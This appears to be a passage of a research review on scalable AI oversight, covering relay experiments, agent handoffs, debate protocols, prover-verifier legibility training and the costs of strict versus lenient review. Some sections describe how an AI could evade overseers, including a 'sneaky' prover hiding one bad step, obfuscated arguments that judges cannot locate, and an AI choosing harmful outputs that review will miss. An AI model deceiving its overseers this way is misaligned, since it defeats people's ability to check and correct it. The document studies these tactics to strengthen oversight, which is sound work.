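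One participant recalled ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a definite next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem. A player told Wentworth that most turns repeated earlier work until somebody, usually the same person each time, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn.

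Four out of 40 is a poor result, but the chains were short. Forty-eight hours allowed 288 ten-minute turns, an average of about seven turns, or 72 minutes, per problem. Some of these problems would have taken a single programmer longer than that, and Ought expected the relay to be substantially slower. Only 25 of the chains had more than five players. Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient".

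The result also does little to show whether optimists or pessimists are right, because some optimists predicted it. Before anyone had played, Shah guessed that on one of the harder problems a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone. He later said he would have been much more hopeful with 30 minutes per person.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about AI workers. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so reading wouldn't use up its turn. Its developers can also train every copy to leave notes in the same way, whereas the volunteers had to work out conventions as they went. Wentworth accepts that this is a real advantage. The relay was also a chain in which each player inherited messy, unfinished work, while a worker in the trees that Christiano had in mind receives a self-contained question.

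### AI agents with a restricted view

More recent experiments use AI agents. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules and compared two ways of learning them. In one, a single agent plays eight times and remembers everything. In the other, eight agents play once each, and each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changes every time, so a note is useful only if it states something about the rules. The limit is long enough for the designer of each game to state all its rules, and all six models tested scored at least 4.61 out of 5 when given the designer's note.

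All six models learned less in the relay than when one agent kept its whole history. Over the last four games of each sequence, gpt-6.1-sol scored 3.77 and reached the goal in 57 per cent of games in the relay, compared with 4.41 and 74 per cent as a single agent. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as a single agent on its fourth game, and for the other two it did worse.

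Liu then varied what the agents could see. These are the scores of gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where the relay cost it most:

| What the playing agent has | What the writer of the note has seen | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every game so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier game | No note | 4.29 |
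| Its own memory of every earlier game | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent didn't lower the score as long as the new one received the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only when a player compares several games, and an observation that means nothing on its own doesn't get into the note. This is a problem of dependency width, since the player has to see the records of several games together. Consistent with this explanation, the relay lowered gpt-6.1-sol's score by only 0.03 points on the games it could solve alone within two attempts, but by 1.01 points on those that took it more than four attempts or that it never solved. Instructions to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help.

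This is better evidence for the critics' claim about context than the 2018 relay, because it has a proper comparison. But the games are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work. People may also do better. In an earlier experiment that Liu describes, chains of human players who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts, though those players could pass on routes as well as rules.

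There is also a theoretical argument that an ideal single agent with full context can do at least as well as a team. The team's messages are all derived from that context, so the agent could write the same messages to itself and continue as the team would. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, formalise this argument and test it on questions that require combining several facts. Across four models and two sets of questions, they gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the units of text that a model produces while reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent correct, compared with 37.6 per cent for a team that worked through the steps in sequence and 34.2 per cent for one that solved roughly independent sub-tasks in parallel.

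The differences are modest, and not every model showed them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions, the sequential team scored 66.0 per cent and the single agent 60.0. The theory also assumes that an agent uses everything in its context perfectly, but real models get worse as the context fills up.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh that deterioration against the information lost at each handover. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. In their illustrative figures, its chance of error rises from about 1 per cent on the first transaction to 19 per cent on the hundredth. If a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, each handover adds a 2 per cent chance of failure. On a ledger of six transactions, the single agent has a 92 per cent chance of finishing without error, and the series of agents has a 91 per cent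 chance. At 20 transactions the chances are 57 per cent for the single agent and 71 per cent for the series, and at 100 they are 0.002 per cent and 16 per cent.

Anchan and Sen measured both effects separately and predicted that five-step agents would start to win at a depth of 10. The team of agents did win at the three depths they tested, 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one model on one task, and no depth near the predicted crossover, but the result shows that full context isn't always an advantage. A ledger is a favourable case for splitting, because a short summary can carry most of what the next agent needs. The researchers also chose the split themselves.

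Most of the difficulty may lie in choosing the split. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert-designed decomposition raised GPT-5's score on a context-heavy task from 57.0 to 96.5. Six automated systems for organising teams of agents failed on the same task, and on almost everything else in the comparison they did worse than sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common.

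### Larger trees and longer thought

Shah replies to arguments from human organisations partly by appealing to scale. If every worker can ask two sub-questions and developers repeat the amplification step 100 times, the result approximates an organisation of 2^100 workers, or about 10^30. No human institution comes close to that size, and methods that are hopeless for 41 programmers might work there. Wentworth answers that bureaucratic problems seem to get worse as organisations grow, and that one could defend any failed method by supposing it works at a size nobody has tried.

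Shah conceded much of this. He agreed that scale is a reason for optimism only if a small team at least slightly outperforms an individual with the same time limit, a medium team outperforms a small one, and so on. That can be tested with few workers. A larger team can make up for short turns when it is known in advance how to split the task, as in the million-step puzzle run that Anchan and Sen mention, but it doesn't obviously help a worker who needs to see several things together.

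Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, points out that a person thinking alone also works through sub-questions. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head may first work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend may likewise ask what the friend enjoys or has complained about. So a hard problem may still split into smaller ones even if one person can solve it alone.

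However, Harth concludes that the tree would still do worse than one person with plenty of time. A lone thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer suggests a better question. A worker with an hour can do this only a few times and has to put everything into words for the others. In Harth's simple model, each answered sub-question increases progress by a fixed fraction. If a worker in the tree asks 20 questions and each answer increases progress by half, the worker's progress multiplies by about 3,300. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much per question needs about 16,200 questions to catch up, which takes less than a day at five seconds each. The worker has to stop after an hour, but the lone thinker can continue for as long again, by which point their progress has multiplied by 11 million.

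The worker could ask others which question to pose next, but Harth thinks finding the ideal questions is about as hard as solving the problem. The fractions in the model are guesses, and an AI worker may alternate thousands of times before its context fills up. The argument is therefore much stronger against ten-minute workers than against long-running agents. But it does explain how work made up entirely of small steps can still be hard to divide among people who each see only a few of them.

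### Checking work that somebody else has split

Checking intellectual work may still split into small pieces even where doing the work does not. Harth is much more hopeful about debate than about amplification for this reason, and gives an example from linear algebra. The exercise is to show that for any linear map T on seven-dimensional space, the map T² + T + I is never nilpotent, which means that no power of it is zero. (I is the map that changes nothing.) Because seven is odd, T multiplies some non-zero vector v by a real number λ. So T² + T + I multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is always positive. Applying the map repeatedly therefore never turns v into zero.

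A student may need a long time to think of looking at v. Once the proof exists, Harth can divide it into seven claims, and the judge has to verify only the one in dispute. If that is the claim that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, the judge needs only school algebra and needn't know what a linear map is. Liu's games show a similar gap. One model reached the goal in 0.6 per cent of games without help and in 95.8 per cent with the designer's note. Discovering the rules could require comparing several games, but one game is often enough to test a proposed set of rules.

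Proofs and games have a clear standard of success, which contracts and device designs lack. To judge whether a clause harms the owner's business, a checker may need to know as much about the business as the person who drafted the clause. So the reply answers the objection that splits are hard to find, provided the AI can find them, but leaves much of the objection about context unanswered.

According to Ought, the faulty line in its longest relay gave the wrong starting value to the record of which digits a number contains. A judge who was shown that line and told what it was for could probably have confirmed the mistake within one turn, but debate would have had to add someone with a view of the whole program to find it first.

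## The view that overseers should accept only work that comes in checkable form

Both views so far depend on what difficult work is like. An overseer can avoid that question by rejecting any output, however good, that doesn't come with a justification in an approved form. The overseer might require a claim tree with at most five levels, an argument that would still hold if it contained any ten mistakes, or a proof that a program can check. Everything the overseer accepts then has small parameters.

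### Making the parameters small by rule

The case for this rule is that it prevents harm if some excellent work has no readable justification. An overseer who assumes that all such work has one may approve something harmful, while an overseer who follows the rule only loses the work. Safety then doesn't depend on whether superhuman work is naturally simple. That affects only how much good work is rejected, which a developer can estimate on problems with known answers.

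The rule can also help with obfuscated arguments, such as the false claim that a number is prime because none of many ranges contains a factor. A limit on depth and branching would not exclude this argument, but a robustness requirement would, because an error about a single range is enough to invalidate it. An overseer can see this weakness without finding the error. An honest debater whose number is prime couldn't use the argument either, but could submit a short machine-checkable proof of primality instead. Similarly, the guarantee for the honest side in prover-estimator debate covers only stable arguments.

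Which work an overseer accepts depends heavily on the limits chosen. A limit of five levels admits Tree B, which has three, and excludes Tree A, which has twenty. A limit of three sub-claims per claim admits Tree A and excludes Tree B. An overseer who imposed both limits would reject both trees, even though a debate over either one follows a single path to one leaf. Requiring an argument to survive ten mistakes would exclude every long calculation whose result depends on every step.

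Some software teams already enforce limits of this kind. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines, all written by the company's coding agent, Codex. The code for each area of the business has six layers, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. This rule forbids at least half of the 30 possible dependencies of one layer on another, and automatic checks block any violation. No such check exists for an argument in words. An AI can present two sub-claims as independent when one relies on the other, and the overseer would have to understand the argument to notice.

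### Training a model to be checkable

An overseer who accepts only checkable work loses less work if the AI has learned to make its work checkable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this to models from the GPT-4 family. They compare this aim to requiring courts to explain their decisions in written opinions. A strong model, the prover, solved school arithmetic problems, and a much weaker one, the verifier, judged whether each solution was right. In the main runs, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover.

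The training went in rounds. First the prover wrote many solutions, some of them wrong, and the researchers used the known answers to train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then they trained the prover in two roles. It earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, which had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The researchers added the new solutions, including those that had fooled the verifier, to its training data for the next round, so the same tricks were less likely to work again.

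Kirchner and colleagues want the result to satisfy two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. They prove that if a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, the game has a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when both conditions can hold. Real neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so in their experiments they aim for approximate completeness and soundness.

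To test whether the training helped people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on the original model's. After the checkability training, they judged the prover's solutions about as well as the original model's.

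This worked only when the gap between the models was neither too large nor too small. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The method also requires problems with known answers and domains where people can state their reasons. Kirchner and colleagues give recognising a face as an example of something people do easily but can't justify to others.

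### The accuracy given up

The checkable prover improved only half as much as the one trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 per cent for the checkable model and 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness, so the checkable model gives about a quarter fewer correct answers.

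Much of this loss may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer in whatever way works best and training another to write the justification. Kim and Lee later did this with small, older models. They trained a solver for accuracy, froze it, and trained a "translator" to turn its solutions into checkable ones without changing the answer.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
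|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |

The last two rows differ by about one problem. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and they say the 22.3 per cent may be low partly because that model couldn't reason before writing its proof. The solver also fails on 43 per cent of school arithmetic problems, so it is far from superhuman, and a translator might have much more to explain when the work is superhuman.

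Kim and Lee's definition of checkability suits an acceptance rule better than the original definition. Their definition requires the verifier to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones, so an AI that fails on some problems can still give checkable proofs on others.

Evidence on models not trained to be checkable is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, accuracy correlated at −0.39 with this kind of usefulness. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, third on accuracy, ranked first. Helping a weaker model finish a problem is different from helping it find an error, although the measure partly predicted how well weak models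 could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise reports a weak and variable link between a model's ability and how much its written reasoning reveals. For one small model, the link was positive in mathematics and often negative elsewhere, while another showed a negative link in mathematics and a positive one in code. So checkability doesn't consistently come with lower ability, but developers can't count on more capable models being easier to check.

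The share of tasks left without acceptable work can also fall quickly once a developer trains for a particular check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training against a program verifier raised the success rate on one set of programming tasks from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. An overseer who accepted only verified programs would have had none for about a third of the tasks before this training and for about one in fifteen afterwards.

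### Oversight on a budget

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks discussions of oversight focus too much on actions that no human could ever understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central case is an AI that takes many actions, each of which people could assess given enough time. They don't have that much time for every action, so oversight research aims to get better judgements from the same amount of human work.

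Suppose a developer has 2,000 hours of reviewing time and an AI that produces 10,000 code changes. The reviewers can spend 12 minutes on every change or four hours on each of 500. If a typical flaw takes an hour to find, they will miss most flaws under the first plan and leave 95 per cent of the changes unread under the second. The better plan for training depends on how much the model learns from each judgement. Shlegeris points out that larger models might learn more from each one, in which case a developer should collect fewer, more careful judgements than is usual now.

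He also separates throughput, the number of judgements a budget buys, from delay. A slow review leaves agents waiting for permission to act, and training on an AI's current behaviour works less well when judgements arrive late. If these quantities are what matter, no structural parameter has to be small in every case, because a developer can pay for extra hours on an unusually tangled change or tolerate a few bad judgements among thousands.

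Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the main debate papers, endorsed the quantitative account in the comments. He described doubly-efficient debate, where people could check every step given enough time, as its purest form. He added that obfuscated arguments bring back some non-quantitative aspects. A judge given a few more hours still couldn't tell which range contains the hidden factor.

Shlegeris accepts that some actions are so subtle that checking one would take more resources than the whole project, and that for those actions the distinction disappears. But he expects the first highly consequential models to be not much smarter than people, and he finds it implausible that their dangerous actions would be that subtle. His disagreement with supporters of a strict rule is therefore partly about timing.

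### When strictness pays

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 outputs are correct. A strict overseer accepts 60 per cent of the correct outputs and one in a thousand of the wrong ones, so it accepts 5,400 correct outputs and one wrong one. A lenient overseer accepts 95 per cent of the correct outputs and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, so it accepts 8,550 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones. Each accepted correct output is worth 1, and rejected outputs are worth nothing. The table shows the total value under each overseer.

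| Cost of accepting one wrong output | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,399 | 8,500 |
| 10 | 5,390 | 8,050 |
| 50 | 5,350 | 6,050 |
| 100 | 5,300 | 3,550 |
| 200 | 5,200 | −1,450 |
| 1,000 | 4,400 | −41,450 |

The lenient overseer accepts 3,150 more correct outputs than the strict one but also 49 more mistakes, so strictness is better once a mistake does more than about 64 times as much harm as a correct output does good. If that ratio is above 171, the lenient overseer would do better to accept nothing.

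The threshold depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. It falls to about 7 if half the outputs are correct and rises to about 707 if 99 per cent are. A more reliable AI therefore weakens the case for the strict rule, unless people also give it work in which mistakes do more harm.

Competition weakens the case further. A rival with the lenient rule gets 58 per cent more correct work from the same AI. Suppose each mistake causes society a loss of 200, but the developer responsible bears only a tenth of it. The developer's total is then 5,380 under the strict rule and 7,550 under the lenient one, although society is far better off under the strict one. A developer that is alone in adopting the strict rule gives up work without preventing its rivals' mistakes. The rule would probably need the force of law, or an agreement among developers, to last in areas where the rejected work is valuable.

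### Errors that someone has hidden

The 5 per cent in the example covers only ordinary mistakes. An AI that wants a harmful output accepted can choose one that the lenient overseer will miss. If each ordinary mistake subtracts 10 from the lenient overseer's total and a harmful output of this kind subtracts 10,000, adding one to the 10,000 outputs lowers the total from 8,050 to −1,950.

Average accuracy barely reflects the difference. The lenient overseer gave the right verdict on 95 per cent of the original outputs, and the extra mistake lowers this by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The strict overseer is right only 64 per cent of the time because it rejects so much good work. A careful review of 500 randomly chosen outputs would have about a 5 per cent chance of including the harmful one.

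Kirchner and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky prover's solutions. Over successive rounds the average rating rose, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The prover had learned to put one bad step among many good ones. An overseer who judged these solutions by their average rating would have trusted them more as the deception improved.

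However, the strict overseer does better only if its error rate stays low when an AI is trying to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers to fool already trained verifiers. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Those with a hundredth resisted every attack after the initial round. But each attack lasted at most 8,000 training steps, and the researchers say there is no simple way to test against all possible provers.

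The budget view can also allow for hidden errors by directing more oversight to the actions that could do the most damage. One participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post suggests that people inspect code before it runs if a trusted model flags it as suspicious. This is sensible as long as the trusted model flags the code that contains hidden errors. For actions that could do severe and irreversible harm, the strict rule looks better, and its drawbacks are tolerable if such actions are a small part of the work.

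### When output outruns review

Organisations that receive more work than they can check have mostly relaxed their checks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

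This did the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little information about long-term maintenance. The measures also wouldn't reveal a deliberately hidden flaw that nobody had found.

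Lopopolo explicitly defends a similar choice at OpenAI. Humans may review Codex's changes but don't have to, and few checks can block a change, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This applies the budget view to a case near the top of the table, where mistakes have minor consequences. The same team strictly enforces its structural limits, but mainly so that later agents can understand the code.

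The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, paid for reports of security flaws and received a flood of worthless AI-written ones. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, the project's creator, Daniel Stenberg, first made people declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open new accounts. The project ended the payments in January 2026. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that bogus reports sometimes took a long time to debunk. Yet the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* mentions that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. His earlier rules concerned who or what had written a report, which he couldn't verify. Requiring a test that makes the program fail would have been easier to enforce, though it would exclude real flaws that are hard to reproduce.

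Academic publishing shows how a demand about form can lose its value. Reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, and Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that AI has ended this connection by making good prose easy to produce. Journals and conferences have responded mostly with AI tools that help people decide faster. After one conference, AAAI-26, tried AI-written reviews, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reported that 53.9 per cent of surveyed authors and reviewers considered them useful, but 49.4 per cent thought they missed points that a human would probably have caught. An overseer who demands a particular form therefore needs one that is hard to imitate with bad work. A machine-checked proof meets this condition for the statement it proves, but a tidy five-level argument in fluent prose may not.

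## How many claims are contested, and how much rests on each

An argument can obey every limit on its form and still contain a false step. If a debate over the argument goes well, the judge has one contested claim to settle. This keeps the judge's work small only if somebody can identify that claim.

### Errors that nobody can locate

The main evidence that this can go wrong comes from debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which the debaters knew more physics than the judges. The researchers recruited judges online and kept only those who passed a short reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

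Most of the tricks that dishonest debaters used had a remedy. In a debate about melting icebergs, for example, one debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and the air bubble inside it. With AI debaters, the opponent could ask a copy of the debater, saved when it first used the phrase, to clarify it. The copy's answer couldn't depend on which meaning later became convenient. Another rule deducted a little from debaters' scores when they chose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains these points on reaching it.

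That rule doesn't help if the honest debater knows that there is a mistake but not where it is, as with the false proof of primality described earlier. Barnes and Christiano's version uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can't say which claim is false, only that a standard test shows the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater can then reply that the proof behind that test contains a mistake too. Each debater now says that the other's argument contains an error but can't locate it. If the judge checks individual steps, all of those in the honest argument and almost all of those in the dishonest one will be correct.

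A judge could probably tell these two apart, because the honest proof is fairly short and an error in it would be much easier to find than a factor. Barnes and Christiano accept this, but they worry because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied and saw no general way to distinguish them from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a leaf to favour the honest side.

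They also give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. So exactly one is false, and someone who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which.

To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Exactly one of these claims is false if A is false, and both are true if A is true. The debater can defend "if A, then F" in the same way. Every round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, arranged like Tree A. A judge who checks one at random has about a one in a million chance of finding the false one.

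The experimental evidence is thin. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said her team had written and reviewed a number of obfuscated arguments but hadn't robustly shown that debaters can make them in general. She thought some of the arguments about mechanics looked suspicious because physicists would normally use a simpler approach based on energy, but said she would have no such instinct about quantum physics. When a reader of the original post proposed debating whether an argument was obfuscated, Barnes replied that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to justify to a judge.

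Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough that a random search would find an error, or robust enough that it stays correct unless it contains many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. The protocols that followed combine both conditions in a single number, ρ^d, which is low when the tree is shallow or its claims are insensitive.

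### An opponent who only has to give probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true. Unlike the opponent in earlier debate protocols, Bob doesn't have to find the error.

1. Alice says whether the top claim is true, and Bob states a probability that it is.
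2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible pattern of true and false sub-claims. With three sub-claims, there are eight patterns.
4. A trusted random draw selects a pattern according to Bob's probabilities, and the combining rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too low, she gains the verdict minus that probability. If she said it was too high, she gains the probability minus the verdict. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
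5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that one. At a leaf, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level. On Tree B, with ρ = 4, they are 1/64 at the top, then 1/16, then 1/4, and 1 at the leaf. Alice also receives an opening reward of 1/256 if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime and repeatedly halves the range of possible factors up to its square root. Suppose also that whenever a range contains a factor, exactly one of its halves does. Bob says that one half contains a factor and that each is equally likely to. This is consistent with his earlier statement that the number isn't prime, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. If the judge could check a range after 20 halvings, Bob would give that range a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of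 containing a factor. Alice can say that he should have been even more confident that it doesn't contain one. She will almost always win about a millionth of a point, but about once in a million debates she will lose nearly a whole point. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never had to find a factor.

An honest Alice can profit from Bob's mistakes because she knows the answers. At each level she continues with the sub-claim where his probability is furthest from the truth. Eventually Bob has to change his answer or the judge contradicts him, and by then the stakes are high enough to make up for any losses she took earlier.

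Bob could avoid this by spreading his error across many sub-claims. Suppose Alice's claim is true but needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and exactly 50 support it. Bob says that exactly one of the 50 is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His probability for each paper is only 2 percentage points off, but together his figures imply that the claim is certainly false. The protocol therefore requires stability, which means that if Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the claim is off by at most ρε. In this example, ρ has to be 50.

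An earlier version of the paper wrongly stated this condition using conditional probabilities (the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of 23 July 2026 uses the probability of each sub-claim taken alone. Three of its authors found and fixed the mistake, and they also co-wrote the later protocol described below.

### What the estimator's guarantee costs

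Under the corrected theorem, an honest Alice who can answer all the sub-claims, and whose splits are stable, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can limit her average payoff to η plus 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. The difference in payoff between always being right and always being wrong is therefore about 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for Tree B and 1/2,097,152 for Tree A.

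Bob can reduce η by doing more computation. The bound on the work in one debate is proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d³/η², where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) comes from the 2^q patterns of answers. The proof constructs Bob by starting with equal probabilities for all patterns and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. The number of corrections can grow with 2^q, each correction covers 2^q patterns, and Bob has to write out all 2^q probabilities.

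The margin has to be smaller than the payoff difference, or a dishonest Alice could earn as much as an honest one. To guarantee that training makes Alice right on at least 95 per cent of questions, the paper sets η to a hundredth of 1/ρ^(d+1). Leaving out n and the unknown constant, the bound is then about 5 × 10^22 for Tree A and 4 × 10^101 for Tree B, though each tree has only about a million leaves. Tree B has the low sensitivity the protocol needs, but its 99 sub-claims per claim make the bound impractically large.

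Brown-Cohen and colleagues take q to be constant and say that the method saves work when ρ is much smaller than q. That is correct for large enough trees, but with η set as above, the work grows as ρ^(2d) and the number of leaves as q^d, so the method can save work only if q is greater than ρ². If ρ is 4, q has to be at least 17, which makes 2^(3q) about 2 × 10^15. With the figures for Tree B, the bound falls below the number of leaves only once the tree is about 130 levels deep.

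Making Tree B narrower doesn't solve this. Alice could divide the 99 papers into two groups and claim a certain number of supporters in each, then divide those groups again. Both claims would have to hold at every split, which gives each split a sensitivity of 2. Getting down to single papers takes up to seven splits, so one level with a sensitivity of 4 becomes seven levels whose sensitivities multiply to 128.

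A practical estimator might need far less computation than the bound. A neural network can judge that most of 99 papers look sound without listing 2^99 patterns. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to train him, because its corrections require the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. It assumes that Bob can adapt to a fixed Alice, so the paper recommends that developers update Bob several times for every update to Alice.

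### Measuring how much rests on each sub-claim

Li and colleagues later designed a protocol that needs the same stability but avoids the factor 2^(3q). It relies on an exact way of calculating sensitivity.

Suppose Alice has split a claim and said which sub-claims are true. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse the verdict on the claim. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in each critical set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight across all sub-claims. It equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

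This definition gives the figures used so far. In Tree B, every critical set contains at least 17 of the 66 supporters, so a weight of 1/17 for each supporter is enough. The total is 66/17, or about 4, and no other weighting gives a smaller total. With s supporters out of 99, the total is s/(s − 49), which is 5.5 for 60 supporters and 9.2 for 55. In Tree A, each of the two sub-claims is critical by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 2.

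The sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as on the combining rule. If she says that a computation went wrong because its first half did, only the first half needs any weight, and the sensitivity is 1. Her claim that a million steps contain an error is therefore robust if she can point to it, whereas a claim that there are no errors is fragile.

### Sampling the sub-claims

The protocol uses these weights to decide what the judge looks at. Alice splits the claim and answers each sub-claim, and she loses at once if her answers don't lead to the verdict she is defending. Bob then calculates the sensitivity, and Alice loses if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After d levels, the judge answers the question at the leaf, and Alice loses if her answer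 differs from the judge's.

To see why this catches lies, suppose Alice's verdict on the current claim is wrong. The combining rule would give the right verdict if all her answers were right, so some of them must be wrong. Correcting all the wrong ones would reverse her verdict, so together they form a critical set. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer. Alice must then defend that answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the probability that she has lost or is defending a wrong answer in front of the judge is at least 1/ρ^d.

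Bob only has to understand how the claim depends on its sub-claims, and doesn't need an opinion about which of them are false. For a majority rule, the weights are easy to find, but an arbitrary rule on 99 sub-claims could have an enormous number of critical sets. Li and colleagues assume a simple combining rule that everyone agrees on in advance.

An honest Alice never loses as long as she can find splits within the limit and answer their sub-claims correctly. The judge can therefore repeat the debate and reject Alice's claim if she loses even once. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one applies to every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does.

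The limit on sensitivity doesn't exclude the false proof of primality by itself, because each halving of a range has a sensitivity of only 2. Alice would need about a thousand halvings to get from a 617-digit number down to ranges that a person could check. The rules have to limit depth as well, because with that many halvings the chance of catching her in one run could be as low as 1 in 2^1000.

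### Five arguments and their cost

The table shows how many runs give a 99 per cent chance of catching a lie, if the judge takes one minute per run and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Argument | Sensitivity at each level | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree B, with 66 of 99 in support | 4, 4, 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 5 hours |
| Ten claims, each supported like Tree B's, all of which must hold | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 1 in 640 | 2,946 | 49 hours |
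| Tree B, but with only 50 of 99 papers in support at the top | 50, 4, 4 | 1 in 800 | 3,682 | 61 hours |
| Tree B, but with only 50 of 99 in support everywhere | 50, 50, 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 | 4.8 years |
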